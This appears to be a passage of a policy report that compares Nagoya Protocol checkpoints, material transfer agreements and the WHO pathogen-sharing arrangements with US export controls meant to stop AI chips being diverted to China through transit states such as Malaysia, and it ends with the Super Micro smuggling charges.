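| Checkpoint communiqué | Result of an end-use check | BIS keeps it in an internal system |
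| Clearing-House | None | A chip registry could fill this gap if other governments had access |
| EU user's file, passed to the next user | Seller's records and customer screening | The file doesn't have to travel with the chip |
| User country's duty to act | Trade agreements and the threat of US penalties | No common treaty |

The lack of a certificate is probably the most serious gap. A Malaysian official who finds a pallet of servers has no published permit to check it against, which is why Johari asked for a list.

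### What a chip holder still needs

The holder of a diverted chip needs no patent or market approval, but running the chip does require other things. Writers on chip controls have said little about whether any of these requirements gives officials leverage, so we have to examine the requirements themselves.

Import clearance is the obvious place to ask for a chip's serial number and the buyer's name, because every imported chip should pass through customs. But a chip may enter a transit country with accurate papers and leave with false ones, or none. A record of arrival would still be useful because an inspector could later ask the importer to produce the chip.

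Electricity offers better leverage over large sites. A big data centre needs official approval, and Malaysia used its list of approved projects to send instructions to all 117 within weeks of the US blacklisting. A government could also require each approved site to declare its chips and their serial numbers every year as a condition of staying open. This is the closest of the possible chip checkpoints to the approval a company needs before it can sell a medicine. But a few hundred servers could run in an ordinary industrial building that already has a power connection, and Malaysia would have no control over the electricity used by servers already diverted to China.

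The need for software updates gives the manufacturer more leverage than it gives any government. A chip keeps working on old software, and anyone can download or copy standard drivers. Nvidia could reserve technical support for registered owners, but that would inconvenience a smuggler's customer, who needs the machine to keep running as before, less than a large company that uses the newest models.

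Servers also break, and owners need spare parts. BIS seems to regard servicing as something it could restrict. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), BIS told genuine data-centre operators in May 2026 that they need not stop using or servicing their chips "until further notice", but did not define a genuine operator. A manufacturer's repair centre could compare each serial number with a register and report mismatches. But an independent workshop could do the repair without checking the register, and an owner with many servers could take parts from the broken ones.

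Officials probably have the most power over an honest or half-honest buyer when it wants to buy again. Because chips age quickly, a serious data-centre company will want newer ones within a few years and will need a clean record to get them. BIS already relies on this. After the audit, it marked the buyers in the 23 missed checks for extra scrutiny before any future export. Under the November rule, data centres that keep serving Chinese companies without a licence risk future export restrictions. This threat has little effect on a shell company set up for a single deal. It is also weaker if the buyer can get a good enough chip from a Chinese manufacturer.

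Together, these needs are weaker than a drug company's need for market approval, because there is a way around each one. They could still reach large operators that buy openly and repeatedly, but would do very little about a reseller who plans to vanish.

### Why a transit state would run a checkpoint for Washington

Many of the Protocol's members can expect help in return for their checks, but a transit state that checks US chips can't expect the same. It must also staff the inspections, which may drive away data-centre investors or buyers who prefer less scrutiny.

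Fear of losing trade is currently the main reason for countries to cooperate. Under the November rule, countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower standing in the US control system. Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, told parliament that the government would enforce export laws to protect its semiconductor trade with the United States, worth 233 billion ringgit. He also cited a $15 billion Google project in Malaysia. Malaysia would accept US conditions on chips that American companies make there, but not conditions that stopped Chinese or other companies from investing and making chips for their own markets, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026).

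Threats may produce only minimal cooperation. A government that wants to avoid penalties may circulate a blacklist, announce a review and make a few arrests without looking hard for chips that are already gone. BIS would then have to decide whether the country was tolerating evasion, with little independent evidence from inside the country. Strict enforcement in one country can also push resellers to another. The November rule partly addresses this by covering five countries at once and letting the Commerce Secretary add more.

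A reward might work better than threats alone. The Gulf agreements already exchange access to advanced chips for security commitments. Washington could similarly offer Malaysia quicker licences for chips going to sites that a Malaysian registry covers. It would also have to share what it knows about buyers, which could be difficult because companies treat their customer lists as commercial secrets and Malaysia is considering a public registry. The two governments could follow the Clearing-House, which allows names to stay confidential, and share buyers' names only with customs officials.

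## Transfer contracts and what they bind

Even if a transit state has little reason to check chips for Washington, the seller can impose conditions on the buyer by contract. People who exchange biological samples have done this for decades with material transfer agreements, which set the terms on which a sample passes from one holder to another.

Suppose an institute sends a yeast strain to a university. The agreement will usually name a permitted use, such as research on fermentation, and may rule out all others. It also has to cover onward transfer. The institute can forbid the university to pass the strain on, or it can allow transfers if the next holder accepts the same terms, which is a pass-on duty. The university may have to report its results and any transfers. The agreement usually covers changes of purpose too, so if the research leads to a brewing product, the university may have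 to stop and ask for new permission or make a payment agreed at the start.

A contract for AI chips could include the same kinds of terms, though the change of use that worries the seller's government is from civilian to military.

### Three ways to write the contract

Under the Nagoya Protocol, these conditions are usually part of the mutually agreed terms, which each provider and user negotiate. A provider can fit the contract to the project, but the results vary widely. Strobeyko observes in *When science meets sovereignty* that without standard international rules, the incentives to enter and keep such deals differ sharply from case to case. A company that dislikes one country's conditions may look for similar material in a country with fewer.

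Crop breeders found case-by-case contracts especially awkward, because a single wheat variety can have ancestors from many countries. The International Treaty on Plant Genetic Resources for Food and Agriculture (ITPGRFA), in force since 2004, gave them one contract with fixed terms for a list of major crops. The treaty operates under the Food and Agriculture Organization of the United Nations (FAO).

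The third model came out of a dispute over bird flu samples. In early 2007 Indonesia stopped sending them to the World Health Organization (WHO) after learning that an Australian company had developed a vaccine from an Indonesian strain. Countries settled the dispute in 2011 with the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework, which has two standard agreements, one for laboratories in the WHO's influenza network and one for recipients outside it.

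| | Bilateral contract under the Protocol | Plant treaty agreement | Influenza agreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who agrees | One provider and one user | Each provider and each recipient, on the same text | Network laboratories accept one text; outsiders sign another with the WHO |
| Passing the sample on | Depends on the contract | Allowed under a new copy of the agreement | Outside the network, only to someone who has signed with the WHO |
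| Move to commerce | Often new talks with the provider | A payment, if other breeders cannot freely use the product | Companies promise benefits in advance |
| Who can enforce | The two parties | The two parties or FAO | Mainly the WHO, against outsiders |
| Central record | None of the contract itself | Reports of agreements made | Database of sample movements |

The ITPGRFA's *Standard Material Transfer Agreement* (2006) allows recipients to use seeds for research, breeding and training for food and agriculture, but not to develop drugs or industrial chemicals. A company that sells a new variety and stops others from breeding with it owes 0.77 per cent of its sales of that variety to a common fund. If others may breed with it freely, payment is voluntary. A company can instead choose to pay 0.5 per cent of all its sales of that crop, whether or not the products contain treaty material,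 so that no one has to trace a variety's ancestry.

Breeders use the agreement heavily. FAO's *Report on Implementation and Operations of the Multilateral System* (2025) counts 116,763 agreements up to 1 August 2025, covering more than 7 million samples, with recipients in 189 countries. About 87 per cent of the samples came from a small group of international institutions, and the supply of AI chips is similarly concentrated. About 9 per cent of the agreements were with recipients in countries that had not joined the treaty, so a contract can bind a breeder whose government has accepted no obligations under it. This matters for AI chips because no treaty covers them.

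The influenza framework works on a much smaller scale. A company signs once with the WHO and can then receive samples repeatedly. According to WHO's *15 years of PIP implementation*, more than 100 such agreements exist, and they have secured about 11 per cent of future pandemic vaccine production. Manufacturers that use the network also pay annual contributions, which have raised $350 million so far. *Message from the Head of the PIP Framework Secretariat, Anne Huvos* calls the framework the only functioning global system of its kind for public health.

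The Influenza Virus Traceability Mechanism, a database for tracing virus samples, is closer to a chip registry than anything under the Nagoya Protocol. Laboratories in its network log pandemic-risk influenza samples and their movements, including shipments to companies outside the network, so users can look up which company received a particular virus. But the database depends on laboratories entering their shipments, and it covers only influenza viruses with pandemic potential.

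### The unfinished pandemic annex

Governments are now trying to build a similar system for other dangerous pathogens. The World Health Assembly, the WHO's decision-making body, adopted the WHO Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025 but left the rules on sharing pathogens and benefits to an annex. Countries can't sign the agreement until the Assembly adopts that annex.

The PABS annex is still unfinished. Buder (2026) explains in *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* that the World Health Assembly extended the talks by a year in May 2026 and asked for legally binding contracts between users and the WHO. More than 80 countries, many of them African, had already submitted draft standard contracts in December 2025. The European Union and other industrialised countries objected to imposing full contracts from the earliest research onwards, arguing that heavy obligations would slow science, burden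 small companies and encourage people to bypass the system.

In July 2026 the African countries and the EU each presented a model. The African model would keep samples and raw data under the control of provider countries and bind users early. The EU model would connect existing laboratories and databases through common rules. Before a sample moves between laboratories, both would require a binding agreement covering its intended use, safety, identification and permitted onward transfers. Both would also give each sample a permanent identifier that stays linked to any genetic sequence taken from it. The identifier would not itself create a legal obligation, as Buder points out, and neither does a serial number on a chip.

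When talks resumed in September, nearly all the regional groups that spoke at the opening called for binding contracts (Cullinan, 2026, *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma*). That round ended without consensus, though delegates saw their positions converging, according to *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026). After another round in November, WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gave May 2027 as the target.

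In *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations*, a briefing for the campaign group Knowledge Ecology International, Love (2026) doubts that access contracts are the right tool, because a company can often get the same pathogen from another source and it may be impractical to prove which sample it used. Love would enforce benefit-sharing when governments authorise and buy the vaccine, whatever its origin. The argument is persuasive for vaccines but helps less with chips, whose holders need no market approval.

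### The holder who never signed

A contract binds the people who agree to it. If the university gives its yeast to a brewery without any paperwork, the institute can pursue the university for breaking the agreement but will usually have no contract claim against the brewery. Treaties have the same limit. Aubry, Walckiers and Frison note in *Keep talking while everything gets sequenced* that an obligation in international law applies only to parties that have consented to it.

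The plant treaty tries to get around this by requiring a new contract for every transfer. A recipient who passes seeds on must do so under the standard agreement and notify the treaty's governing body. The next holder either signs the agreement or accepts its terms by opening and using a package that contains them. An FAO legal paper describes the terms as applying to all successive transfers, which happens only if each new holder accepts them. A treaty committee stated this condition in FAO (2012) when it considered how to bind later recipients to one of the payment schemes.

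One careless transfer can break the chain. If holders include the terms in nine transfers out of ten, a sample that has changed hands five times has only about a 59 per cent chance of still carrying them. The person who breaks the chain may have the least to lose, such as a doctoral student who posts some seeds to a friend and then leaves the university.

The agreement also releases a recipient from responsibility for what the next holder does, once the recipient has passed on the terms and sent the notification. This is sensible for seeds, because few gene banks would send out thousands of samples if they had to answer for every breeder who received one. A chip distributor could abuse the same rule by transferring chips to a shell company and completing the required paperwork to escape further responsibility.

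Payments under the agreement go to a common fund, so a gene bank gains little by suing a seed company that hasn't paid. As a third-party beneficiary, meaning an outsider to whom the contract gives rights, FAO can start a dispute in the provider's place. It can also demand information from both parties, and samples if necessary, and take an unresolved case to arbitration.

So far FAO has had little occasion to use these powers. FAO's *Report on the Operations of the Third Party Beneficiary* (2023) records no information about possible breaches between the governing body's sessions of 2022 and 2023, although anyone may submit it. The main direct cost of the enforcement system in 2023 was $5,832 for a computer server. Its reserve for disputes was $283,280, which might not pay for one hard-fought arbitration against a large company.

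The absence of complaints is weak evidence that almost everyone complied, though they may have. The agreement lets providers send out seeds without tracking individual samples, so a gene bank would rarely know if a recipient broke the terms. FAO can also act only against the provider and the recipient, not against somebody who received seeds without the agreement.

Members have resisted providing much more information under the treaty. At their November 2025 session in Lima, Morocco proposed collecting providers' reports on agreements and sharing them confidentially with the governing body. The proposal was dropped after Canada opposed it, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 24–29 November 2025* (2025). At the same session, members failed to agree on a revised standard agreement after 12 years of negotiations. Developing countries wanted every user to take a subscription,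 while many developed countries wanted to keep the option of single access.

The WHO's influenza agreements leave a smaller gap. An outside company must sign an agreement with the WHO before it can lawfully receive a sample from the network, and it may pass the sample only to another company that has signed one. The WHO therefore has a direct contract with each lawful holder outside the network and doesn't rely on each holder to bind the next. It still has no contract with a company that isolates the virus directly from a patient.

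### Resale clauses for chips

The influenza model is probably better for chips, because buyers have few other suppliers. The manufacturer could sign a contract with every approved holder and allow resale only among them. No government requires such contracts, although Belfield's chip registry would supply the record they need.

Simpler resale clauses already exist. Sellers of controlled goods commonly make buyers promise to obey export laws. Since March 2024, EU sanctions have required exporters of certain sensitive goods, including processors, to put a ban on re-export to Russia in their contracts with buyers in most countries outside a group of close partners. The contract must provide adequate remedies for a breach, and an exporter that learns of one must tell its national authority.

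Under the European Commission's model clause, the buyer also agrees to use its best efforts to stop resellers further down the chain from defeating the ban. This is weaker than the plant treaty's pass-on duty because the next buyer, such as a trader in Dubai, doesn't have to accept the clause.

Patent law doesn't help the manufacturer reach that trader, at least in the United States. In *Impression Products v. Lexmark* (2017), Lexmark had sold printer cartridges at a discount to customers who promised not to pass them on when empty. Another company acquired the empties, refilled them and resold them. The Supreme Court held that Lexmark could not use its patents against that company, because a patent holder's rights in an item end when it sells the item. Any remaining claim was under Lexmark's contracts with the customers.

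US export law goes further than either contracts or patents. It forbids anyone to buy, sell, store, use or service a controlled item they know was involved in an export violation. A broker in Bangkok can therefore break US law without having seen the original contract, though prosecutors must show that the broker knew of the violation.

A contract could add the buyer's consent to inspection, which export law doesn't provide. The plant treaty's third-party clause is a good starting point. A chip contract could allow BIS, or an independent auditor, to demand proof of where each chip is and to inspect it. Refusing entry would then be a breach, and the manufacturer could cancel pending orders without proving diversion. BIS also wouldn't have to rely on a manufacturer to act against one of its own best customers.

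US arms sales offer a working precedent. Governments that buy weapons through the Foreign Military Sales programme must agree not to transfer them without US consent, and they accept monitoring of their use. But unlike a reseller set up for one deal, these governments will still exist in ten years and will want spare parts.

### Leases and repairs

A supplier that leases a chip keeps title to it. If the customer secretly sells a leased server, the buyer generally doesn't become its owner, and the lessor can demand it back even though the buyer never signed the lease. The main weakness of a contract is that it binds only its signatories, and a lease addresses this better than a pass-on duty does, though some legal systems protect buyers who acted in good faith. A lessor also has its own reasons to count the machines, since it will want them back or want to be paid for them.

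Leasing computers is an old practice. IBM only leased its tabulating machines until an antitrust settlement in 1956. Server makers still offer leases, and Bloomberg reported in October 2025 that investors were raising money for a company that would buy Nvidia chips and rent them to the AI developer xAI. These are financing arrangements, and the owners care more about collecting rent than policing the chips. Using leases for export control, by requiring exporters to keep title to chips sent to high-risk countries, is still only an idea.

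Under a lease, the manufacturer would have to keep billions of dollars of ageing equipment on its books, or find a financier willing to do so and to carry out inspections. Title is also of little use if the chips have reached China, where a court may be unwilling to return them to an American company. A lease would work best in a country such as Malaysia, where the owner could go to court while the servers were still in the building.

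Supplier-controlled maintenance has worked for the machines that make chips, which need regular attention from specialists. When the United States barred Americans in October 2022 from supporting advanced Chinese chip factories without a licence, American toolmakers withdrew staff. AI servers are easier to maintain, and independent workshops already repair them. Reuters reported in July 2025 that about a dozen small firms in Shenzhen were repairing Nvidia AI chips, mostly models that the United States had banned from sale to China. One firm said it repaired up to 500 chips a month.

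To shut out those workshops, Nvidia would have to design its servers to reject replacement parts it had not approved, as some phone makers have done. No rule requires this for AI chips. The restriction would also affect lawful owners who repair their own machines, and the workshops would try to find a way around it.

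## How the Protocol's checkpoints have performed

The Protocol's members agreed to review its effectiveness periodically. In their first review, in 2018, they found that compliance and monitoring needed more work, according to the CBD Secretariat, the Convention's permanent staff. They scheduled the second for their October 2026 meeting in Yerevan, Armenia. The Secretariat's *Second assessment and review* gives 28 February 2026 as the deadline for members' national reports.

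The Convention on Biological Diversity's May 2026 analysis, compiled by its secretariat, is probably the best evidence of what checkpoints have done so far. Its figures are as of 9 March 2026.

### What the figures rest on

By that date, 96 of the 142 members had sent a report. For the other 46, the secretariat searched the Clearing-House and the plans and reports that countries submit under the Convention. These sources can show that a country has a law or named an authority, but they seldom show whether a checkpoint has ever received information from a user.

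The national reports are questionnaires that governments complete about themselves. Many questions offer the answers "yes", "yes, to some extent" and "no", and the secretariat noticed that countries seemed to apply different criteria in choosing between them. The secretariat's main sources include no inspections and no evidence taken directly from researchers or companies. A government that has neglected its checkpoint has some reason to describe it favorably, though many governments were frank about their problems.

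Some of the members' answers are inconsistent, and some totals don't add up. In 2018, 41 members said they required users to give information to a designated checkpoint, but only 29 had designated one. The total for members that take account of health emergencies in their access rules is given as 81, but the breakdown shows 45 answering "yes" and 16 "to some extent", which makes 61. These inconsistencies don't change the general picture, but they make differences of one or two countries too unreliable to mean much.

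The secretariat divides most of its counts by all 142 members, so a country that sent no report counts as if it had answered "no". The 66 members that require users to report are 46 per cent of the membership but 69 per cent of those that sent in a report. If all 46 countries that sent no report also had such a rule, the share of the membership would be 79 per cent. The true share is probably close to 46 per cent, since a government with a working system has little reason not to report it.

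### How many checkpoints work

| | February 2018 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the Protocol | 105 | 142 |
| Have an authority that deals with access requests | 57 | 105 |
| Say they require users to report to a checkpoint | 41 | 66 |
| Have at least one checkpoint | 29 | 65 |
| Have a checkpoint that received information from users | No figure | 33 |
| Pass that information to the provider country and the Clearing-House | 9 | 15 |

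The number of members with a checkpoint more than doubled in eight years. But half of the 66 countries that require users to report could not say that their checkpoints had received anything during the reporting period. Of the 33 that had received something, only 15 published communiqués. Eleven informed the provider country in some other way, and some of these probably published communiqués as well, so at least seven countries collected information from users and sent none of it to the country that supplied the material.

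A checkpoint that has received no information has not necessarily failed. A small country with few laboratories may have hardly any users of foreign genetic resources, and users may not yet have reported to a checkpoint set up last year.

Coverage also varies by region. Among western European and similar countries, 94 per cent of members have a checkpoint, compared with 26 per cent in the Asia-Pacific and 35 per cent in Africa. Many of the countries without checkpoints are better known as providers of genetic resources than as users, so the share of the world's research that takes place in countries with a checkpoint is probably higher than the overall figure of 46 per cent. However, the United States has joined neither the Convention nor the Protocol, so a company that takes a sample to a laboratory in Boston will not meet a checkpoint there.

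A few countries ask for reports more often than the Protocol requires. Users in Belarus must report the results of their work by 1 February each year, whether the material entered or left the country. Finland requires anyone importing genetic resources to notify the authority within a month, in addition to the EU's two declarations. The Finnish rule is more interesting for chips because it creates a record when the item arrives, rather than when a user receives a grant or finishes a product.

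### Permits, certificates and communiqués

The secretariat also counted the documents. Members reported issuing about 24,253 permits and had published 6,269 certificates. Sixty-four countries had issued permits, but only 34 members had published certificates, so at least 30 of the 64 had published none. Fifteen countries had published a total of 371 communiqués.

That makes roughly one certificate for every four permits, one communiqué for every 17 certificates, and one communiqué for every 65 permits. For several reasons, the last ratio does not mean that checkpoints detect about 1.5 per cent of what leaves provider countries.

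A communiqué usually describes a user who came forward with papers in order, and it doesn't record a breach. A country where 900 lawful users all file declarations and 100 unlawful users file nothing could publish 900 communiqués without detecting any breaches. If a neighbouring country required no declarations but sent inspectors into laboratories, it could catch half of its unlawful users and publish no communiqués.

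The number of permits is also a poor base for the calculation. Some reported permits, such as ordinary export permits, may have nothing to do with access rules. Most were for non-commercial research, which may end without a product or outside grant that would trigger a declaration in the EU. A permit may go to a local scientist who never sends the material abroad, or to a visitor from a country with no checkpoint. The permits and the published documents may not cover exactly the same years.

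The most important gap is that these counts leave out anyone who takes a sample without asking. Nobody knows how many breaches occurred, so the share that was found is also unknown. Estimating that share would require a different method, such as choosing products or published papers at random and tracing the biological material in each.

Little information travels through the system. Over more than 11 years in force, the Protocol has produced 371 communiqués, or about 32 a year worldwide. BIS, with its handful of officers abroad, made more than 50 times that yearly number of post-shipment end-use checks in fiscal year 2025. The two aren't equivalent, but communiqués could be expected to outnumber checks because a form costs much less than a visit.

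Provider countries publish only a small share of their permits as certificates. When a permit isn't published, a checkpoint abroad has nothing to compare with the user's papers. The shortage of information therefore begins with the provider countries, even if every user follows the rules.

### Breaches and penalties

Seventy-eight members say they have measures to ensure that people on their territory obtained genetic resources lawfully. Nineteen of these had dealt with a breach, and 11 had cooperated with another member over an alleged one. Most of the rest said they had found no breaches or had no occasion to cooperate. The secretariat concludes that identified non-compliance is "very low".

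That is weak evidence of good behaviour, because only 33 members had received any information at a checkpoint, so at least 45 of the 78 had received none. Those countries would find a breach only through an inspection, through a complaint or by chance.

The 19 also include provider countries enforcing their own access rules to protect their own resources, which they would do without a treaty. Benin regularised cases in which people had taken material without its consent, the Dominican Republic and Ethiopia mentioned cancelling contracts, and Kiribati bars offenders from future research there. Enforcing another country's rules is harder, and it is the task that matters for chips.

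Germany offers the most detailed account of how the checkpoints have performed. In several cases, users could not at first show that they had consent and a contract from the provider country. German authorities fined two of these users, and the others later produced the documents.

In one German case, a communiqué worked as the Protocol's designers intended. Officials in the provider country read it and told their German counterparts that the user's documents were not valid access documents. The Germans made the user apply for the right ones, and the provider country issued them. The file would have looked complete if nobody in the provider country had read the communiqué.

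In other German cases, officials inspecting users found material that might have come under a foreign access law, and they wrote to the provider countries to ask. Some sent helpful answers, but others never replied. Without a reply, officials could not tell whether the foreign law applied and had to drop the proceedings, even though a breach may have occurred.

This would be a serious risk for a chip checkpoint in a transit state, whose officers can't look up US licences themselves. They would need a quick answer from Washington, since the owner could go to court for the goods' release or ship the next consignment through another port.

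The United Kingdom looked for users who had not come forward. The criteria for whether a project falls under the rules are complicated, so data scientists at the UK authority built a tool to sort research projects automatically. It assessed 62,973 projects, more than staff could have assessed by hand, and people then reviewed those it marked as possibly within the rules. The authority has sent 12 advisory letters to non-compliant organisations, explaining how to comply.

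The Convention on Biological Diversity's analysis doesn't link the letters to the software or give the number of projects the software picked out, so dividing 12 by 62,973 would be meaningless. The method still deals with the main weakness of checkpoints better than anything else in the review, because it doesn't depend on users reporting themselves. For chips, a government could compare public information about data centres, such as planning applications and advertisements for rented computing power, with the sales that exporters have reported. A site offering thousands of AI chips with no reported sales to it would deserve a visit. But the method would miss a buyer who keeps a few servers in a warehouse and advertises nothing, just as it would miss a scientist without a public grant.

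The idea of enforcing foreign permits may already be familiar to Malaysia. Its biodiversity law, Act 795, requires the national authority to act to prevent the use or sale in Malaysia of foreign biological material that lacks the provider country's permit. The United States is now asking Malaysia to do something similar for chips, though with no prospect that it would enforce Malaysian permits in return.

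### Cases in court

Some of the best-known court rulings on genetic resources concern domestic laws, patents and the EU's rules, and they show the limits of documents in other ways.

In 2018, the High Court of the Indian state of Uttarakhand ruled against Divya Pharmacy, a maker of traditional medicines. The company argued that only foreign firms had to share benefits under India's biodiversity law. The court disagreed, interpreting the law in light of the Protocol. Divya Pharmacy operated in India, so officials had access to its factory and accounts.

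In 2005 Ethiopia signed a contract giving a Dutch company access to varieties of teff, a cereal Ethiopians have grown for thousands of years, in return for a share of the benefits. The company went bankrupt in 2009, but a related company kept a patent on teff flour. A court in The Hague struck down the patent in 2018, in a dispute between two Dutch businesses to which Ethiopia was not a party. Although Ethiopia had signed a contract in advance with a known partner, it had no practical way to enforce it after that partner went bankrupt. An exporter would be in the same position if a shell company confirmed receipt of 100 servers and then closed.

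A group of plant breeders challenged the EU regulation in court over the burden of documenting the origin of material used in long breeding programmes. In 2015 the EU's General Court dismissed the case without deciding whether they were right about the burden. It held that they had no standing to challenge the regulation directly, because it applied to them only as members of a general class of users.

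Brazil regulated the use of its native species long before it joined the Protocol in 2021. In 2010 its environmental agency fined the cosmetics company Natura 21 million reais for using native species without authorisation. Companies complained that authorisations took years. A law passed in 2015 replaced most prior permits with an online register, and offered relief to companies that brought past use into compliance. Users must register their work before they apply for a patent, publish results, send samples abroad or sell a product. Brazil gave up some control at the start in exchange for records at later stages. The choice between licensing every chip sale and requiring sellers to register it is similar.

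### Why so few checkpoints work

Members cite missing laws as one reason their checkpoints are incomplete. Some, such as Bolivia and the Comoros, are waiting to adopt access rules before they finish designating checkpoints. Only 66 members say they have all the measures they need, and another 44 have some. Côte d'Ivoire received requests, mostly from collections, to regularise earlier access, but had no legislation for processing them.

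Even with a law, an environment ministry can't easily give orders to a patent office or a customs service. Members named this among the main obstacles, along with a lack of resources for working across agencies. A customs service may see little benefit in collecting forms for the environment ministry, particularly when the forms concern another country's plants. Some governments, including South Africa, Spain and Zambia, have set up coordinating bodies to deal with this. Others warned that such bodies can add delays if nobody has the staff to run them.

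Staffing is a problem almost everywhere. In some countries, the official responsible for the Protocol is the only contact for the Convention's secretariat and must also follow international negotiations, implement the Protocol at home and do other work. That may help explain the unanswered German letters. Assessing requests for access can require knowledge of genetics, biotechnology, biodiversity law and contract negotiation, and few ministries have people with all of these skills.

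Members also described the lack of digital systems and standard methods for tracing material as an important technical obstacle. Donors often pay for a database as a short project, but somebody has to maintain it after the project ends. The EU has an advantage because its online declaration system connects to the Clearing-House and lets officials publish a communiqué easily. Sarawak, a Malaysian state, has tried tracking individual products. In one project, indigenous communities record their activities through a mobile app, the system stores the records on a blockchain, and shoppers can scan a code on each product to check its origin. Because these producers want buyers to know where their goods came from, the project gives little guidance on tracking goods whose holders want to hide them.

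Confidentiality explains some of the missing communiqués. If a German user marks crucial information as confidential, the authorities contact the provider country's authorities directly instead of publishing a communiqué. Other countries found that the information they received didn't fit the communiqué form. Exchanges outside the communiqué system may serve the provider country just as well, but they don't appear in the public statistics.

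Some of these obstacles would be smaller for chips. The United States already has its export rules, BIS has a far larger budget than a typical biodiversity office, and every chip has a maker that can give it a serial number. But persuading one agency to work for another would still be hard, and it would be harder between countries than within one.

### Who bears the burden

Scientists have complained for years that access rules obstruct ordinary research. In a letter to *Science* titled *When the cure kills*, Prathapan and colleagues (2018) argued that the Convention's system had made it harder to study and exchange specimens, including in the countries it was meant to help. More than 170 scientists from 35 countries signed the letter and wanted the treaty's members to make non-commercial biodiversity research easier.

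User complaints that reached the Convention on Biological Diversity concern outdated information in the Clearing-House, long waits for clear answers from officials, and procedures that differ by country. In Cameroon, a researcher first obtains consent that lasts a year, negotiates terms with the material's providers during that year, and then applies for a permit. Peru both issues a resolution and signs a contract. Palau's law requires every agreement to contain 14 elements, including intellectual property and liability. A botanist comparing related plants in all three countries would have to complete all three procedures before collecting anything, even if the project had no commercial aim.

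The secretariat accepts much of this in its draft conclusions. The International Indigenous Forum on Biodiversity (IIFB) reproduces the draft with its own edits in its statement *Second assessment and review of the effectiveness of the Nagoya Protocol* (2026), which describes the diversity of national approaches as a key challenge for users. The draft recommends clear step-by-step procedures, standard forms and model contract clauses. The forum wants indigenous peoples and local communities to take full part in writing the procedures, since they often hold the resources or knowledge in question.

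Provider countries have two main answers. First, they say users don't meet their obligations. Some governments said that few users engage with them and that reports on research arrive late once people have the material. Second, a project can begin as pure science and lead to a product. If a country waives its conditions for non-commercial research, it may have no leverage over a company that later uses the results. Samples collected for health research or a pandemic response raise the same worry. The Cali Fund, a voluntary arrangement under which companies are supposed to pay for using genetic data, is nearly empty, which gives these countries little reason to trust goodwill.

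Several countries have tried to reduce the burden on users while keeping control over access. Malaysia lets non-commercial researchers replace the full benefit-sharing agreement with a statutory declaration that they have no commercial purpose. It also charges them less and decides their applications faster. Members of Uruguay's national research system file a sworn statement each year. In Costa Rica, where most applications are for non-commercial work, a bill would require consent only for commercial access. In emergencies, Spain can grant access immediately, as it has done once, on condition that the user agrees terms within six months or hands over the net profits made in the meantime.

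The Spanish rule is the most promising of these for provider countries because it sets a definite consequence for failing to negotiate. A sworn declaration is easy to make, and officials would have to find the later product to prove a breach.

Paperwork would be a smaller burden in the chip trade. A taxonomist may handle hundreds of specimens with little money and no lawyer. An AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and its seller already checks customers against export blacklists, so one more form per sale would be a minor expense. Companies would probably object more to identifying their customers and to any delay in delivery. Of the complaints in this dispute, exporters should therefore take those about slow officials most seriously.

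### What the Yerevan meeting decided

The draft decision before the members urged them to "establish and fully operationalize their checkpoints" and to publish what the checkpoints collect. It also expressed concern that many had not published all the required information, and encouraged them to connect national databases to the Clearing-House to make certificates and communiqués easier to publish. The accompanying findings, as reproduced by IIFB, described the limited progress on checkpoints as concerning and noted that countries understand the role of checkpoints differently. They also included the caveat that counting institutions doesn't show whether they achieve anything.

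In August 2026, a preparatory meeting in Nairobi sent a recommendation on the Protocol's review to the meeting in Yerevan. Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported that several of the recommendations from Nairobi and the scientific meeting before it still contained a lot of bracketed text, meaning wording that negotiators had not agreed on.

According to EconoTimes, delegates in Yerevan adopted 14 decisions on 23 October, including two under the Nagoya Protocol. The batch covered compliance and reporting, among other subjects. Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026) reports that countries had agreed all the major texts by the time the conference ended on 31 October, a day late. Most of the arguments concerned money for nature protection, and the CBD Secretariat's closing press release, *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026), summarises nearly 50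 decisions without mentioning checkpoints.

Even if the members adopted the draft's passage on checkpoints unchanged, it would only urge them to do what Article 17 already requires. The passage sets no deadline and no penalty for countries that ignore it. Money will also be short. The draft relies on the Global Environment Facility, an international fund that supports environmental work in developing countries, to help members carry out the Protocol. Delegates in Yerevan pointed to a 27 per cent fall in environmental funding for 2026 to 2030.

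The draft asked the secretariat to propose a method for a third review before the members' next meeting, which Ecuador will host in 2028. In 2024, members approved the method for the second review, and they received the results in 2026. On the same timetable, the next full count of working checkpoints would arrive in about 2030, by which time most of the AI chips on sale today will be obsolete.

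## Smuggling prosecutions and estimates of diverted chips

Nobody knows how many people take genetic resources without permission. The evidence on AI chips is better, because US prosecutors have described several smuggling schemes in detail and researchers have tried to estimate how many chips are diverted. The prosecutions also show how well checks by sellers and officials caught false papers.

Much of what prosecutors have published is still allegation, made in indictments and criminal complaints that a court has yet to test. A guilty plea is an admission that leads to a conviction without a trial, but it settles the facts only for the person who makes it.

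### The Super Micro servers

In March 2026, prosecutors in New York charged three people linked to Super Micro Computer, a server maker in San Jose, California, with conspiring to send servers containing restricted Nvidia chips to China. They were Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a general manager in the Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker.

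According to the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a Southeast Asian firm that prosecutors call Company-1 ordered the servers and claimed to be their end user. Super Micro often assembled them in the United States and sent them through Taiwan to Company-1. Company-1 then allegedly had them repacked in unmarked boxes and shipped to China without a licence.

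Company-1's purchases in 2024 and 2025 were worth $2.5 billion in total, a figure that press reports often give as the value of the diversion. Prosecutors allege that most of Company-1's purchases ended up in China, but they give a value only for late April to mid-May 2025, when they say at least $510 million of servers went there.

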